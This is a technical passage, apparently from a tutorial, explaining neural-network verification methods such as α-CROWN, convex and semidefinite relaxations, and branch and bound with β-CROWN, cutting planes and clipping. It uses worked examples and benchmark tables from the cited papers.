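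α-CROWN finds the slope by gradient ascent. It computes the bound, works out how fast the bound would change with each slope, and moves every slope a small step in the direction that raises the bound. If a slope leaves the range from 0 to 1, it goes back to the nearest end. In the example, the bound is 2a − 2 for a below 1/2 and −2a above it. Starting from a = 0 and moving by a tenth of the derivative, a goes to 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.6, and the bound goes from −2 to −1.6, −1.2 and −1.2. Smaller steps then bring it close to −1. Every bound on the way is sound, so the verifier can stop whenever it likes. The software that trains networks already computes such derivatives automatically, and the whole search runs on a GPU.

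### The triangle relaxation

DeepPoly keeps one lower line per neuron, but a verifier that can afford linear programming may keep both. For an unstable ReLU with input z and output y, the constraints

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

describe a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). This triangle relaxation, which Ehlers used in Planet, is the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u. The verifier combines all the triangles with the equations of the linear layers and minimises the margin over the result.

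Xu and colleagues explain that the best α-CROWN slopes give the same bound as this linear program if both methods start from the same l and u for every neuron. The line a·z is a weighted average of the triangle's two lower sides, with weight a on y ≥ z and weight 1 − a on y ≥ 0, so choosing a slope sets how much the bound relies on each constraint.

In practice α-CROWN can do better, because its l and u don't stay fixed. They come from backward passes that also contain slopes, so better slopes in early layers shrink the triangles in later ones. In the one-input example, let v = y + 1 and feed v into another ReLU. With the lower bound of −2 on y, the computed range of v is [−1, 1], so the new neuron counts as unstable. A linear program built on those numbers gives an upper bound of 0.5 on ReLU(v) − v. Once the slope reaches 1/2, v is known to be at least 0, so the neuron is stable and ReLU(v)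 − v is exactly 0. A linear program can't make the same improvement, because treating l and u as variables would make it nonlinear.

Xu and colleagues plotted this comparison for a trained network. The linear program gave much tighter bounds than untuned slopes did, but tuning the slopes by gradient steps soon gave tighter bounds still. A new linear program built on the improved l and u was only slightly tighter than the tuned bounds. The researchers reported that tuning was one to two orders of magnitude faster than linear programming.

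### The convex relaxation barrier

Given enough time, a user could solve linear programs for the l and u of every neuron, layer by layer, and then one for the property. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) showed that a large family of verifiers, including Fast-Lin, DeepZ, CROWN and DeepPoly, cannot produce tighter bounds than this procedure, though optimising their slopes can bring them close.

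The ceiling also applies to methods that solve the dual problem. These methods search for multipliers on the constraints, and every choice of multipliers proves some bound. Salman and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the best bound from a dual method equals that of the linear program, even when the method starts from the exact ReLU equations instead of the triangles.

On the running network, the triangle relaxation can't prove an upper bound on f below 3. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, both z1 and z2 equal 1, and each triangle allows its ReLU to output 1.5 when the true output is 1. Tuning the slopes of the lower lines doesn't help, because the upper bound on f uses only the upper lines.

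To find out how much this matters for trained networks, Salman and colleagues computed the ceiling itself. They solved two linear programs for every hidden neuron and one for every rival class, on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years. They compared the results with a fast method that sets the slopes by a heuristic, and with the exact solver of Tjeng and colleagues under a one-hour limit. The table shows some of their results for MNIST classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons:

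| Training | ε | Shown to be misclassified or attackable | Not proved robust by exact solver | Not proved by best linear program | Not proved by fast method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against attacks | 0.1 | 16.25% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Standard | 0.03 | 20.43% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| For provable robustness | 0.1 | 14.45% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

In the first row, the exact solver proved robustness for 65.6% of the test images and the linear program for 38.4%. So on at least 27% of the images, the network is robust but no method in the family can prove it. The linear program's extra computation gained less than 10 percentage points over the fast method. On the third network, however, the linear program came within 3 percentage points of the true figure, because training had directly minimised a bound of this type.

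A second experiment used ten images per dataset to measure the largest radius that each method could certify. For MNIST networks with standard or attack-based training, the certified radii were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest change with which an attack succeeded. Part of that gap may exist because the attack can miss adversarial examples. The exact solver's results in the table don't have this problem, and they also show a gap.

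Salman and colleagues list several possible sources of the looseness. Errors in the l and u of early layers carry over into later ones, and every unstable neuron adds some error. The triangles also use a separate interval [l, u] for each neuron, which can lose correlations between neurons in the same layer. This last source causes the looseness in the running network. The linear program keeps the equations that connect z1 and z2 to the inputs, but it builds each neuron's triangle from that neuron's interval alone.

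### Bounding several values together

Since ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2, the output of the running network is

f = (z1 + z2)/2 + (|z1| + |z2|)/2 = x1 + (|z1| + |z2|)/2.

Considered separately, |z1| and |z2| can each reach 2, which gives the familiar bound x1 + 2. But the pair (z1, z2) always lies in the diamond from the previous section, where |z1| + |z2| is at most 2. Therefore

f ≤ 1 + x1 ≤ 2.

This is the true maximum, and finding it required no split. The new constraint on the two ReLU outputs is y1 + y2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 1. The two triangle relaxations together imply only the weaker constraint y1 + y2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 2.

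Multi-neuron relaxations find such constraints automatically. k-ReLU, from *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, 2019), bounds the inputs of k neurons in one layer, along with the sums and differences of those inputs. Here z1 + z2 = 2·x1 and z1 − z2 = 2·x2 both lie in [−2, 2], and these limits describe the diamond exactly. For each of the 2^k on/off patterns, the possible inputs and outputs of the group form a polytope. k-ReLU computes the smallest convex shape around all these polytopes and adds its faces to the linear program as constraints.

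The k-ReLU method enumerates cases only within each group of k neurons, and the rest of the network needs a single analysis. The convex shapes require a lot of computation as k grows. There are also many possible groups, since a layer of 100 neurons has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2022) replaces the exact convex shape with an approximation that can be computed in polynomial time. It also handles activations other than ReLU.

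A relaxation that handles one neuron at a time can also prove f ≤ 2 if it uses the individual inputs to the weighted sum z, not just z itself. In the running network, ReLU(x1 + x2) ≤ 1 + x2, because x1 is at most 1 and 1 + x2 is never negative. Similarly, ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2. Adding the two gives f ≤ 2. The triangle relaxation can't express either inequality because it relates each neuron's output only to that neuron's weighted sum. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) builds a single-neuron relaxation from inequalities of this kind. In its experiments, a fast propagation algorithm that uses them proved more than the best possible method based on triangles. The number of these inequalities can grow exponentially with the number of inputs to a neuron, so a verifier has to generate only the ones that improve its current bound.

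### Joint bounds for a few neurons only

In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) reduce the cost by choosing only two or three neurons to relax jointly and leaving the others with ordinary linear bounds. Their method first runs DeepPoly and scores each unstable neuron by estimating how much its relaxation loosens the output bounds. It then selects the highest-scoring neurons from one layer.

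The method next computes joint bounds in which each chosen neuron has coefficient −1, 0 or 1. With d neurons, 3^d − 2d − 1 combinations involve more than one neuron, which is 4 for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four. For each combination, the method optimises the constant by gradient steps, once with the usual relaxation and once for every on/off pattern of the chosen neurons. The loosest constant among the patterns is valid for all of them. It then uses the joint bounds in linear programs to tighten l and u across the network, and can repeat the procedure up to ten times.

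In Shmuel and Katz's small example network, DeepPoly bounds the output by [−0.15, 40.1], which does not rule out a negative output. Eight joint bounds on two neurons narrow the interval to [0.1, 26.1], which proves that the output is positive.

They built the method into Marabou, an SMT-based successor to Reluplex, and tested it on fully connected MNIST networks. The radius ε was 0.02 for the first two networks in the table, which they tested on 100 images each. For the others it ranged from 0.02 to 0.08, on a single image. Each query had a limit of 14,100 seconds on a dual-core machine. The times are averages over the solved queries:

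| Network | Queries | DeepPoly | Joint bounds for a few neurons | Joint bounds for nearly all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5 layers of 100 | 100 | 97 (129 s) | 100 (67 s) | 40 (5,003 s) |
| Leaky ReLU, 8 layers of 100 | 100 | 33 (501 s) | 98 (294 s) | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14 layers of 28 | 36 | 26 (16 s) | 29 (1,321 s) | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and max | 36 | 18 (6,742 s) | 18 (6,138 s) | 0 |
| ReLU, bilinear and softmax | 36 | 10 (46 s) | 29 (54 s) | 36 (6,485 s) |
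| Leaky ReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18 (19 s) | 27 (22 s) | 18 (50 s) |

In total, Marabou solved 301 of the 344 queries with a few joint bounds and 202 with DeepPoly alone. The eight-layer network accounts for 65 of the 99 additional queries, so the gain depends heavily on the network. In the fifth row, bounding nearly all neurons jointly is worth the computation because it solved every query, though each took nearly two hours.

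These counts include refuted properties, and Marabou split cases after computing the initial bounds, so the counts aren't certified rates. The last column shows Shmuel and Katz's own variant, which applies the same procedure to groups of consecutive neurons throughout the network. They didn't test k-ReLU or PRIMA.

### Semidefinite relaxations

A semidefinite relaxation covers all pairs of neurons at once by tracking products of their values. A ReLU satisfies y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y·(y − z) = 0, the last of which contains the products y·y and y·z. The relaxation replaces each product with a new variable, arranges these variables in a matrix, and requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite. This means that the implied square of any weighted sum of the values is never negative. Products of real values always meet this requirement, so the relaxation is sound, but it is incomplete because some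 matrices that meet the requirement don't correspond to any real values.

Semidefinite relaxations suit regions that limit the Euclidean (ℓ2) distance from a chosen input. Suppose the running network's inputs lie in the disc x1² + x2² ≤ 1. Then z1² + z2² = 2(x1² + x2²) ≤ 2. Triangles use only the separate limits |z1| ≤ √2 and |z2| ≤ √2, so they give f ≤ 1 + √2, about 2.41. But the limit on the sum of squares also implies |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2, which gives f ≤ 1 + x1 ≤ 2. This bound is exact, and the semidefinite relaxation reaches it because it bounds squares. On the original square region, z1² + z2² can reach 4, and the basic semidefinite relaxation gives 2.41. This is tighter than the triangles' 3 but looser than the bound from the joint linear constraint.

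The matrix has one row and one column per neuron, so a network with 10,000 neurons needs about 100 million entries. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the practical limit of general semidefinite methods at about 10,000 neurons, while linear bound propagation reaches millions.

SDP-CROWN, which some of the same researchers published in 2025, avoids the large matrix. It encloses each layer's values in an ellipsoid as well as a box and uses semidefinite theory to derive a formula for linear bounds that hold where the two overlap. The verifier then uses these bounds in ordinary backward substitution. The gain can be large, because the corners of the box around a ball in n dimensions are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. For a 784-pixel MNIST image, that factor is 28.

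SDP-CROWN's ellipsoids must line up with the coordinate axes, but multiplying by a weight matrix usually tilts them, so SDP-CROWN encloses each tilted ellipsoid in a larger axis-aligned one. This loses little precision if training has kept the network's Lipschitz constant low, meaning that the output can't change much faster than the input. In other networks, the axis-aligned ellipsoid can be far too wide in some directions.

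Chiu and colleagues keep the tilted shape by recording it as the image of the previous layer's ellipsoid under the weight matrix. This description is exact for the first layer. They also let the slopes of the linear bounds vary freely, whereas SDP-CROWN takes them from α-CROWN. Their bound requires a large matrix to be positive semidefinite. Checking that directly would be too slow, so they use a scaled form of a simpler test, which passes if every diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Any matrix that passes is positive semidefinite, so the bounds stay sound. The test is also quick for convolutional layers, whose matrices are mostly zeros.

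They tested five convolutional networks trained without any limit on the Lipschitz constant. The MNIST networks have 4,804 ReLUs and the CIFAR-10 networks 6,244. The radius ρ is a Euclidean distance, so it isn't comparable with ε. With ρ = 0.15, an attacker could change one pixel by 0.15, or all 784 pixels by about 0.005. The table gives certified accuracy and average time per image, without branch and bound:

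| Network and training | ρ | Upper limit from attacks | α-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 0.15 | 98% | 3% (2.3 s) | 42% (8.4 s) | 69% (10.1 s) |
| MNIST, against attacks | 0.25 | 98.5% | 0% (2.5 s) | 33% (7.8 s) | 90.5% (4.4 s) |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 8/255 | 75.5% | 5% (2.3 s) | 34.5% (7.4 s) | 51.5% (21.1 s) |
| CIFAR-10, against attacks | 32/255 | 63.5% | 0.5% (2.5 s) | 9% (8.0 s) | 39.5% (24.6 s) |
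| CIFAR-10, against attacks, second network | 32/255 | 53% | 0.5% (2.5 s) | 14.5% (7.3 s) | 37.5% (20.9 s) |

The new method certified 17 to 57.5 percentage points more than SDP-CROWN, but took about three times as long on the CIFAR-10 networks. The gain was only 2 to 11.5 points on nine other networks with low Lipschitz constants, where upright ellipsoids were already nearly tight. Chiu and colleagues describe how to extend the method to per-coordinate regions, but their experiments cover only Euclidean ones, where α-CROWN is weakest. The method currently handles only ReLU networks.

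### What relaxations can express exactly

Two networks can compute the same function and still get different bounds. On [−1, 1], for example, |x| − 1 equals both 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 1) and ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 1. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −2 for the first form and the exact minimum, −1, for the second. A poor bound may therefore come from how the network represents the function, and several theorems establish when a better representation exists.

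Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2020) that, for any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance, some ReLU network approximates the function so that interval bounds on every box are within that tolerance of the function's true range. The theorem does not establish how large that network is or whether training would find it.

In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021), the same three researchers proved that for any network that classifies just three points, interval analysis can't prove some true specification about those points. This is compatible with the first result, which allows a small error and a new network for each tolerance, because the 2021 result fixes the network and requires exact proofs.

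Triangles do better than intervals on functions of one input, but they fail on some simple functions of two. For example, the maximum of two numbers between 0 and 1 can be written as max(x1, x2) = x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). The triangle gives this an upper bound of 1.5, when the exact bound is 1. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2024) shows that no ReLU network can compute the maximum in a way that makes the triangle bounds exact on every box. The theorem covers relaxations that relate each ReLU's output only to its own input. The inequality ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2, which also involves x2, gives the exact upper bound.

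Multi-neuron relaxations can bound the maximum exactly, but they also have a limit. Suppose the first layer computes p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(−x) for x in [−1, 1], and the second computes min(p, q) = p − ReLU(p − q). One of p and q is always zero, so the output is always 0. But any convex set that contains all possible pairs (p, q) contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), and therefore their midpoint (0.5, 0.5), where the output would be 0.5. A verifier that passes a convex set from the first layer to the second therefore can't prove an upper bound below 0.5, however many neurons it bounds jointly within each layer.

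A relaxation that spanned both layers would solve this example. But Mao, Zhang and Vechev proved in 2024 that a relaxation covering any fixed number of neurons and layers has the same difficulty in other networks, even if it covers them optimally. They also found two ways to restore completeness. One is to add a polynomial number of carefully designed neurons to the network without changing its function, though this wouldn't make single-neuron relaxations complete. The other is to divide the input region into convex pieces and bound each piece separately.

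## How does branch and bound reach a definite answer?

Branch and bound divides an undecided problem into cases, bounds each case separately, and divides again wherever the bound is still too loose. Each case has fewer unstable neurons or a smaller input region than the original problem, so its relaxation is usually tighter. Most modern verifiers work this way, as Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) note in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*. The verifier keeps a list of open cases, which at first contains only the original problem, and repeats these steps:

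1. Take a case off the list and compute a bound for it. If the bound proves the property there, the case is closed.
2. Otherwise, look for a counterexample in the case by running the network on likely inputs. If one violates the property, stop and report it.
3. Choose an input or an unstable neuron to split.
4. Put the two resulting cases on the list.

If the list becomes empty, the property holds, because the closed cases together cover the whole input region. If time runs out first, the answer is "unknown".

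### A proof with three cases

Suppose we want to prove that f stays below 2.5 on the running network, where x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1. The linear bound for the whole region is x1 + 2, which reaches 3. The bound is highest at x1 = 1, so that is a sensible place to look for a counterexample, but f is only 2 at (1, 0). (For the property f < 1.5, this input would end the search.) We therefore split on z1:

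| Case | Upper bound on f | Largest value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | x1 + 2 | 3 | undecided |
| z1 off | 0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 + 1 | 2 | proved |
| z1 on | 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 | 3 | undecided |
| z1 on, z2 off | x1 + x2 | 2 | proved |
| z1 on, z2 on | 2·x1 | 2 | proved |

When z1 is off, its ReLU outputs zero and only z2 needs a relaxation. When z1 is on, its ReLU outputs up to 2, and the relaxation of z2 is still too loose. Splitting z2 as well leaves a linear function in each case.

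The proof required five bounds, one more than the four linear problems needed to check every on/off pattern. Branch and bound saves work only when it closes cases early. In a network with 300 unstable neurons, closing a case after ten splits settles up to 2^290 patterns at once.

The overall bound is the worst bound among all the cases. The first split closed one case but left the overall bound at 3, so a verifier that stopped there could report only that f ≤ 3. A complete verifier that stops early can therefore serve as an incomplete one, and its overall bound usually improves with more time.

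### Splitting inputs or splitting neurons

The verifier can instead cut the input box in two. On the running network, halving the range of x1 gives an upper bound of 4/3 for x1 below 0 and 8/3 for x1 above 0. Splitting the x1 > 0 half again at 0.5 gives upper bounds of 1.8 and 2.4. This also proves f < 2.5 with five bounds.

The two methods differ more when the threshold is closer to the true maximum of 2. The three neuron cases prove f < 2.1 with no extra work, whereas halving x1 takes five splits and eleven bounds. Input splitting never proves f ≤ 2, however small the boxes are. At the corner (1, 1), z2 is zero, which is where its ReLU bends. In any box containing that corner, z2 can take both signs, so the upper line rises above the ReLU there and the bound stays slightly above 2.

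Input splitting halves an input's range, which can narrow the range of every neuron in the network. It can be used with any activation function, and each half is still a box, which bound propagation handles directly. Input splitting works well when there are few inputs, as in networks for aircraft collision avoidance, which have five. Halving the range of every pixel in a 784-pixel image once would produce 2^784 boxes, so verifiers of image classifiers usually split neurons instead.

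Several tools use both methods. PyRAT splits inputs on smaller problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks, while CORA splits both at the same time, according to the developers' descriptions in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

### How β-CROWN makes the bound respect a split

Splitting a neuron does two things. It makes the neuron linear, and it excludes the inputs that would put the neuron in its other state. CROWN can use the linearity, but it still computes its bound over the whole input box, including the excluded inputs. The one-input example from the previous section, y = 2·ReLU(x) − x − 1 with x between −1 and 1, shows the effect of splitting at x = 0:

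- If x ≥ 0, then y = x − 1. Over the whole interval its minimum is −2, at x = −1.
- If x ≤ 0, then y = −x − 1. Over the whole interval its minimum is −2, at x = 1.

Each minimum lies outside its own case, and the true minimum within each case is −1. Without the split condition, the verifier still has a bound of −2 and no unstable neurons left to split.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, add the condition by means of a Lagrange multiplier, a number β ≥ 0 for each split. In the case x ≥ 0, the term β·x is never negative, so subtracting it from y cannot give more than y:

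y ≥ x − 1 − β·x = (1 − β)·x − 1 ≥ −1 − |1 − β|.

Here β = 0 gives −2, the same bound as CROWN, and β = 1 gives the exact minimum of −1. In the case x ≤ 0, the verifier adds β·x instead, and β = 1 again gives −1. Every non-negative β gives a sound bound, so the verifier can tune β and the slopes α together by gradient steps.

With only one input, the verifier could simply have shortened the interval. But a split on z1 = x1 + x2 cuts the input square diagonally, and the result is no longer a box. Take the case where z1 and z2 are both on and f = 2·x1. Ignoring the splits gives a lower bound of −2. Subtracting z1 and z2 with β = 1 each gives

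f ≥ 2·x1 − (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 0,

which is exact. In deeper networks, β-CROWN adds each multiplier to the coefficient of its neuron when backward substitution reaches that layer. For fixed multipliers, the amount of computation grows with network size in the same way as CROWN's.

The multipliers also let the verifier detect cases that contain no inputs. Suppose one split requires x ≤ 0 and another requires x − 0.5 ≥ 0. The verifier adds β·x for the first and subtracts β·(x − 0.5) for the second. Together these terms raise the lower bound by 0.5·β. Because β can be as large as we like, the bound can grow without limit, which shows that the case is empty. CROWN alone can't detect this, so branch and bound with CROWN needs a linear-programming solver to be complete.

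For the same l and u, α-CROWN is equivalent to the triangle linear program. Wang and colleagues proved that β-CROWN is equivalent to the same program with the split conditions added. Tuning the bounds on earlier neurons can again give a tighter result, but it involves far more variables. A network with L layers of d neurons each would need on the order of L²·d² slopes, so the researchers made neurons in the same layer share them.

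### What β-CROWN achieved in 2021

Wang and colleagues tested complete verification on three CIFAR-10 networks with 100 properties each and a limit of one hour per property. On the network called Base, the averages were:

| Method | Time | Branches | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming, BaBSR | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
| CROWN bounds without split conditions | 695 s | 119,523 | 17% |
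| Relaxation tighter than triangles, BaBSR | 382 s | 12,005 | 7% |
| β-CROWN, BaBSR | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% |
| β-CROWN, FSB | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% |

BaBSR and FSB, described below, are rules for choosing the next neuron to split. On the other two networks, β-CROWN with FSB averaged 78 and 6 seconds, while the linear-programming method took more than 2,700 seconds on each. The figures for rival methods come from the papers that introduced them, so differences in hardware may explain part of the gap but are unlikely to explain all of it. Dividing average branches by average time gives more than 2,000 branches a second for β-CROWN with BaBSR and fewer than one for linear programming.

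The researchers also stopped the search early and counted how many of 1,000 test images the method had certified. PRIMA, the multi-neuron method from the previous section, was its strongest competitor among linear relaxations:

| Network | CROWN/DeepPoly | PRIMA | β-CROWN | Upper limit from attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 × 100 | 16.0% | 51.0% (159 s) | 69.9% (102 s) | 84.2% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 15.8% | 59.8% (42 s) | 72.7% (7 s) | 73.2% |
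| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 42.1% | 48.3% (176 s) | 51.6% (15 s) | 55.0% |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 24.1% | 24.8% (1.7 s) | 24.8% (1.6 s) | 24.8% |

On the fully connected network in the first row, the verifier spent up to 80% of its time budget tightening neuron bounds with mixed-integer programming before it began to branch, so β-CROWN alone doesn't account for that result. In a separate comparison on 200 images, β-CROWN certified 70.5% on an MNIST network, compared with 43.4% for a semidefinite method. β-CROWN took 21 seconds per image, while the semidefinite method took more than 20 hours.

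Each individual β-CROWN bound is still subject to the convex relaxation barrier, but branch and bound gets past it by examining many small cases.

### The parts of α,β-CROWN

The α,β-CROWN tool combines β-CROWN with other techniques. Its developers say in the report by Kaulen and colleagues that it also uses a mixed-integer solver for some smaller networks.

GPU batching makes the search fast. Open cases don't depend on one another, so the tool stacks many of them into one batch and computes their bounds together, as it stacks the neurons of a layer.

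The verifier must also choose which neuron to split. BaBSR quickly estimates how much each split would improve the bound and chooses the split with the highest estimate. Filtered smart branching (FSB) takes the best few candidates from BaBSR, computes bounds for the cases each would create, and picks the one with the largest improvement. This takes more work per choice but can save time overall by making the tree smaller. On the Base network above, FSB reduced the number of branches by 59% and the time by 48%. On the network called Deep, it reduced the average number of branches from 205 to 41, but the time fell only from 6.1 to 5.7 seconds.

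**Cutting planes.** A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra linear constraint that removes part of a relaxation without removing any real behaviour of the network. The joint constraint from the previous section, y1 + y2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 1, is an example. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) extended bound propagation to constraints that can involve neurons in any layers and the 0/1 switches of the mixed-integer encoding. Its method, GCP-CROWN, gives each cut a multiplier, much as β-CROWN does for each split. An ordinary mixed-integer solver with its branching turned off finds cuts on the CPU while the GPU explores cases. GCP-CROWN was the first verifier to solve every problem in the oval20 benchmark, averaging under 5 seconds each. On the harder oval21 benchmark, it verified twice as many instances as the best tool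 in VNN-COMP 2021.

BICCOS, the method of *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025), gets its cuts from the search itself. Let a1, a2 and a3 be the switches of three neurons, with 1 for on and 0 for off. If the verifier has proved the property for the case where neurons 1 and 2 are on and neuron 3 is off, it can add

a1 + a2 − a3 ≤ 1

to the remaining problem. This constraint excludes exactly that combination. Unlike an ordinary cut, it can remove real behaviour of the network, but only behaviour that the verifier has already proved safe. BICCOS scales to benchmarks that earlier methods with cutting planes couldn't handle.

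**Other activations.** GenBaB extends neuron splitting beyond ReLU. A smooth activation such as tanh has no point that divides it into two straight pieces, so the verifier chooses a split point s and handles the cases z ≤ s and z ≥ s separately. For tanh on [−1, 1], the closest pair of parallel bounding lines is 0.11 apart. Splitting at zero reduces the distance to 0.08 on each half, and splitting again at 0.5 reduces it to about 0.02 on [0.5, 1]. Each split tightens the relaxation, but no finite number of splits makes it exact. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) applies a related idea to a neural network that controls a moving system. Its algorithm splits the controller's neurons and also refines the linear bounds on the system's equations of motion.

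**Clipping.** To save time, branch and bound usually computes bounds for neurons in the hidden layers once, at the start, and reuses them. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) tightens these bounds using linear constraints that the search has already produced. On the running network, the first bound, f ≤ x1 + 2, is below 2.5 wherever x1 is below 0.5, so the property already holds there and only the strip from x1 = 0.5 to 1 needs more work. Computing a new bound on that strip gives 2.4, which completes the proof without further splitting.

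A constraint can also come from a neuron split. Suppose the split requires x1 + x2 ≥ 1. Relaxed clipping shrinks the input square to the smallest box that contains every allowed point, which here runs from 0 to 1 in each coordinate. The lower bound on x1 + 2·x2 then rises from −3 to 0. Complete clipping uses the constraint itself and raises the bound to 1, the true minimum. It does this by choosing a multiplier β to maximise

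β − |1 − β| − |2 − β|.

The graph of this expression consists of straight pieces that meet at β = 1 and β = 2, so its maximum must be at one of those points. The expression equals 0 at β = 1 and 1 at β = 2, so the maximum is 1. For several constraints, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time. In Zhou and colleagues' test, this was over 880 times faster on a GPU than a commercial linear-programming solver limited to ten iterations, with similar accuracy.

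Zhou and colleagues measured the additions side by side. The figures are the percentages of images or instances verified, and the last column is an upper limit:

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | With GCP-CROWN cuts | With BICCOS | With clipping only | With BICCOS and clipping | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional | 71.0 | 71.5 | 76.0 | 74.0 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10, larger convolutional | 47.0 | 49.5 | 51.0 | 49.0 | 51.5 | 65.0 |
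| oval22 | 66.7 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 73.3 | 90.0 | 96.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5 | – | 60.5 | 63.0 | 65.5 | 84.0 |
| TinyImageNet | 67.5 | – | 69.0 | 70.0 | 72.0 | 78.5 |

Cuts contribute most on oval22, while clipping contributes more on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. On CIFAR-100, cuts add 1 percentage point and clipping adds 3.5, but using both adds 6, which is more than the sum of their separate gains. On a small vision transformer, where the tool needs GenBaB, clipping raised the share verified from 59% to 61% and halved the average time.

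### Why tighter bounds can lose

The total time is roughly the number of cases multiplied by the time per case. A bound that takes 1,000 times as long to compute must therefore cut the number of cases by a factor of more than 1,000 to reduce the total time. If each level of splitting doubles the number of cases, that means removing about ten levels.

In the 2021 results, a tighter method needed fewer branches but took longer overall. On the Base network, the relaxation that was tighter than triangles needed 12,005 branches. β-CROWN with the same branching rule needed 42 times as many but finished in about 60% of the time.

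Zhou and colleagues' results for input splitting allow a cleaner comparison, because every column comes from the same basic tool. The times are totals over the verified instances:

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 7.2 million cases, 281 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
| Stability of neural controllers | 142 million, 115 s | 66 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
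| Networks for computer systems | 4.4 million, 1,581 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

Complete clipping always left the fewest cases, but it was fastest on only one benchmark. On the controllers, it eliminated 96% of the cases but saved 27% of the time. On the networks for computer systems, it eliminated about half the cases but took 80% longer than no clipping.

Tight bounds are more likely to be worth computing on hard problems, where the tree would otherwise become enormous. Zhou and colleagues also tried to prove the stability of a controller for a simulated quadrotor. Without clipping, the tool produced no answer in three days. Relaxed clipping took 58 hours, and complete clipping took 22 hours. On a version with a larger region, only complete clipping finished, after about 29 hours and 1.5 billion cases.

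### Learning from failed cases

Branch and bound can waste time proving the same fact in different parts of the tree. Suppose it has split neurons 1, 2 and 3, and finds that no counterexample can have all three on. If the proof depends only on neurons 2 and 3 being on, it also rules out counterexamples where those two are on and neuron 1 is off. A plain search would have to prove this again in that branch.

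NeuralSAT avoids this through conflict-driven clause learning, a technique from satisfiability solvers. Its developers, as reported by Kaulen and colleagues, describe a Boolean search over neuron states, joined to a solver that uses abstractions of the network to check whether a combination is possible. When a combination fails, NeuralSAT records a clause that rules it out, such as "neuron 2 is off or neuron 3 is off". If a later case has neuron 2 on, the clause forces neuron 3 off, so NeuralSAT doesn't need to split on neuron 3. BICCOS adds the same kind of information to the relaxation as an inequality, which can also improve the numerical bounds.

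Elsaleh and colleagues reuse conflicts from one verification problem in the next. Finding the largest radius at which an image is robust, for example, takes a series of queries about the same network. A conflict from one query remains valid in another if the second query's input region and set of forbidden outputs lie within those of the first. On the running network, z1 cannot be off if f is to reach 2.5. This remains true in any smaller square or if f has to reach 2.8, but not if f only has to reach 1. In a search for the robustness radius, conflicts therefore carry over from larger radii to smaller ones, but not from smaller to larger.

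Their method stores the conflicts in a satisfiability solver and calls it at each node of the tree, after ordinary bound propagation. The solver may show that the case is impossible or deduce the states of more neurons. They built the method into Marabou and tested it on the search for a robustness radius, on repeated input splitting, and on finding a smallest set of input features that determines a prediction. It was faster by a factor of at most 1.9.

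### Skipping levels and bounding from the other side

*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents BMiner, a tool that computes fewer bounds along each path of the tree. As a path gets deeper, its bounds usually improve until one proves the case. An ordinary search checks every depth up to that point. BMiner splits several neurons at once, then works back to find the shallowest case it can prove, because a shallower case covers more of the problem.

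If 16 splits are necessary, BMiner can check depths 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and then 12, 14 and 15. That takes eight bounds instead of 16. Another version uses how fast the bound improves to predict where the path will close. In tests on 500 problems from five networks, BMiner reduced average verification time by 17–30%.

The method relies on bounds that rarely get worse after a split. With exact triangle relaxations they never get worse, but α,β-CROWN tunes its slopes again for each case, and a limited number of gradient steps can produce a worse bound. Ren and colleagues found that the bounds never worsened along 97–99% of paths in four of the five networks. In the fifth, this was true of only 72% of paths, though 96.6% of individual splits left the bound unchanged or improved it.

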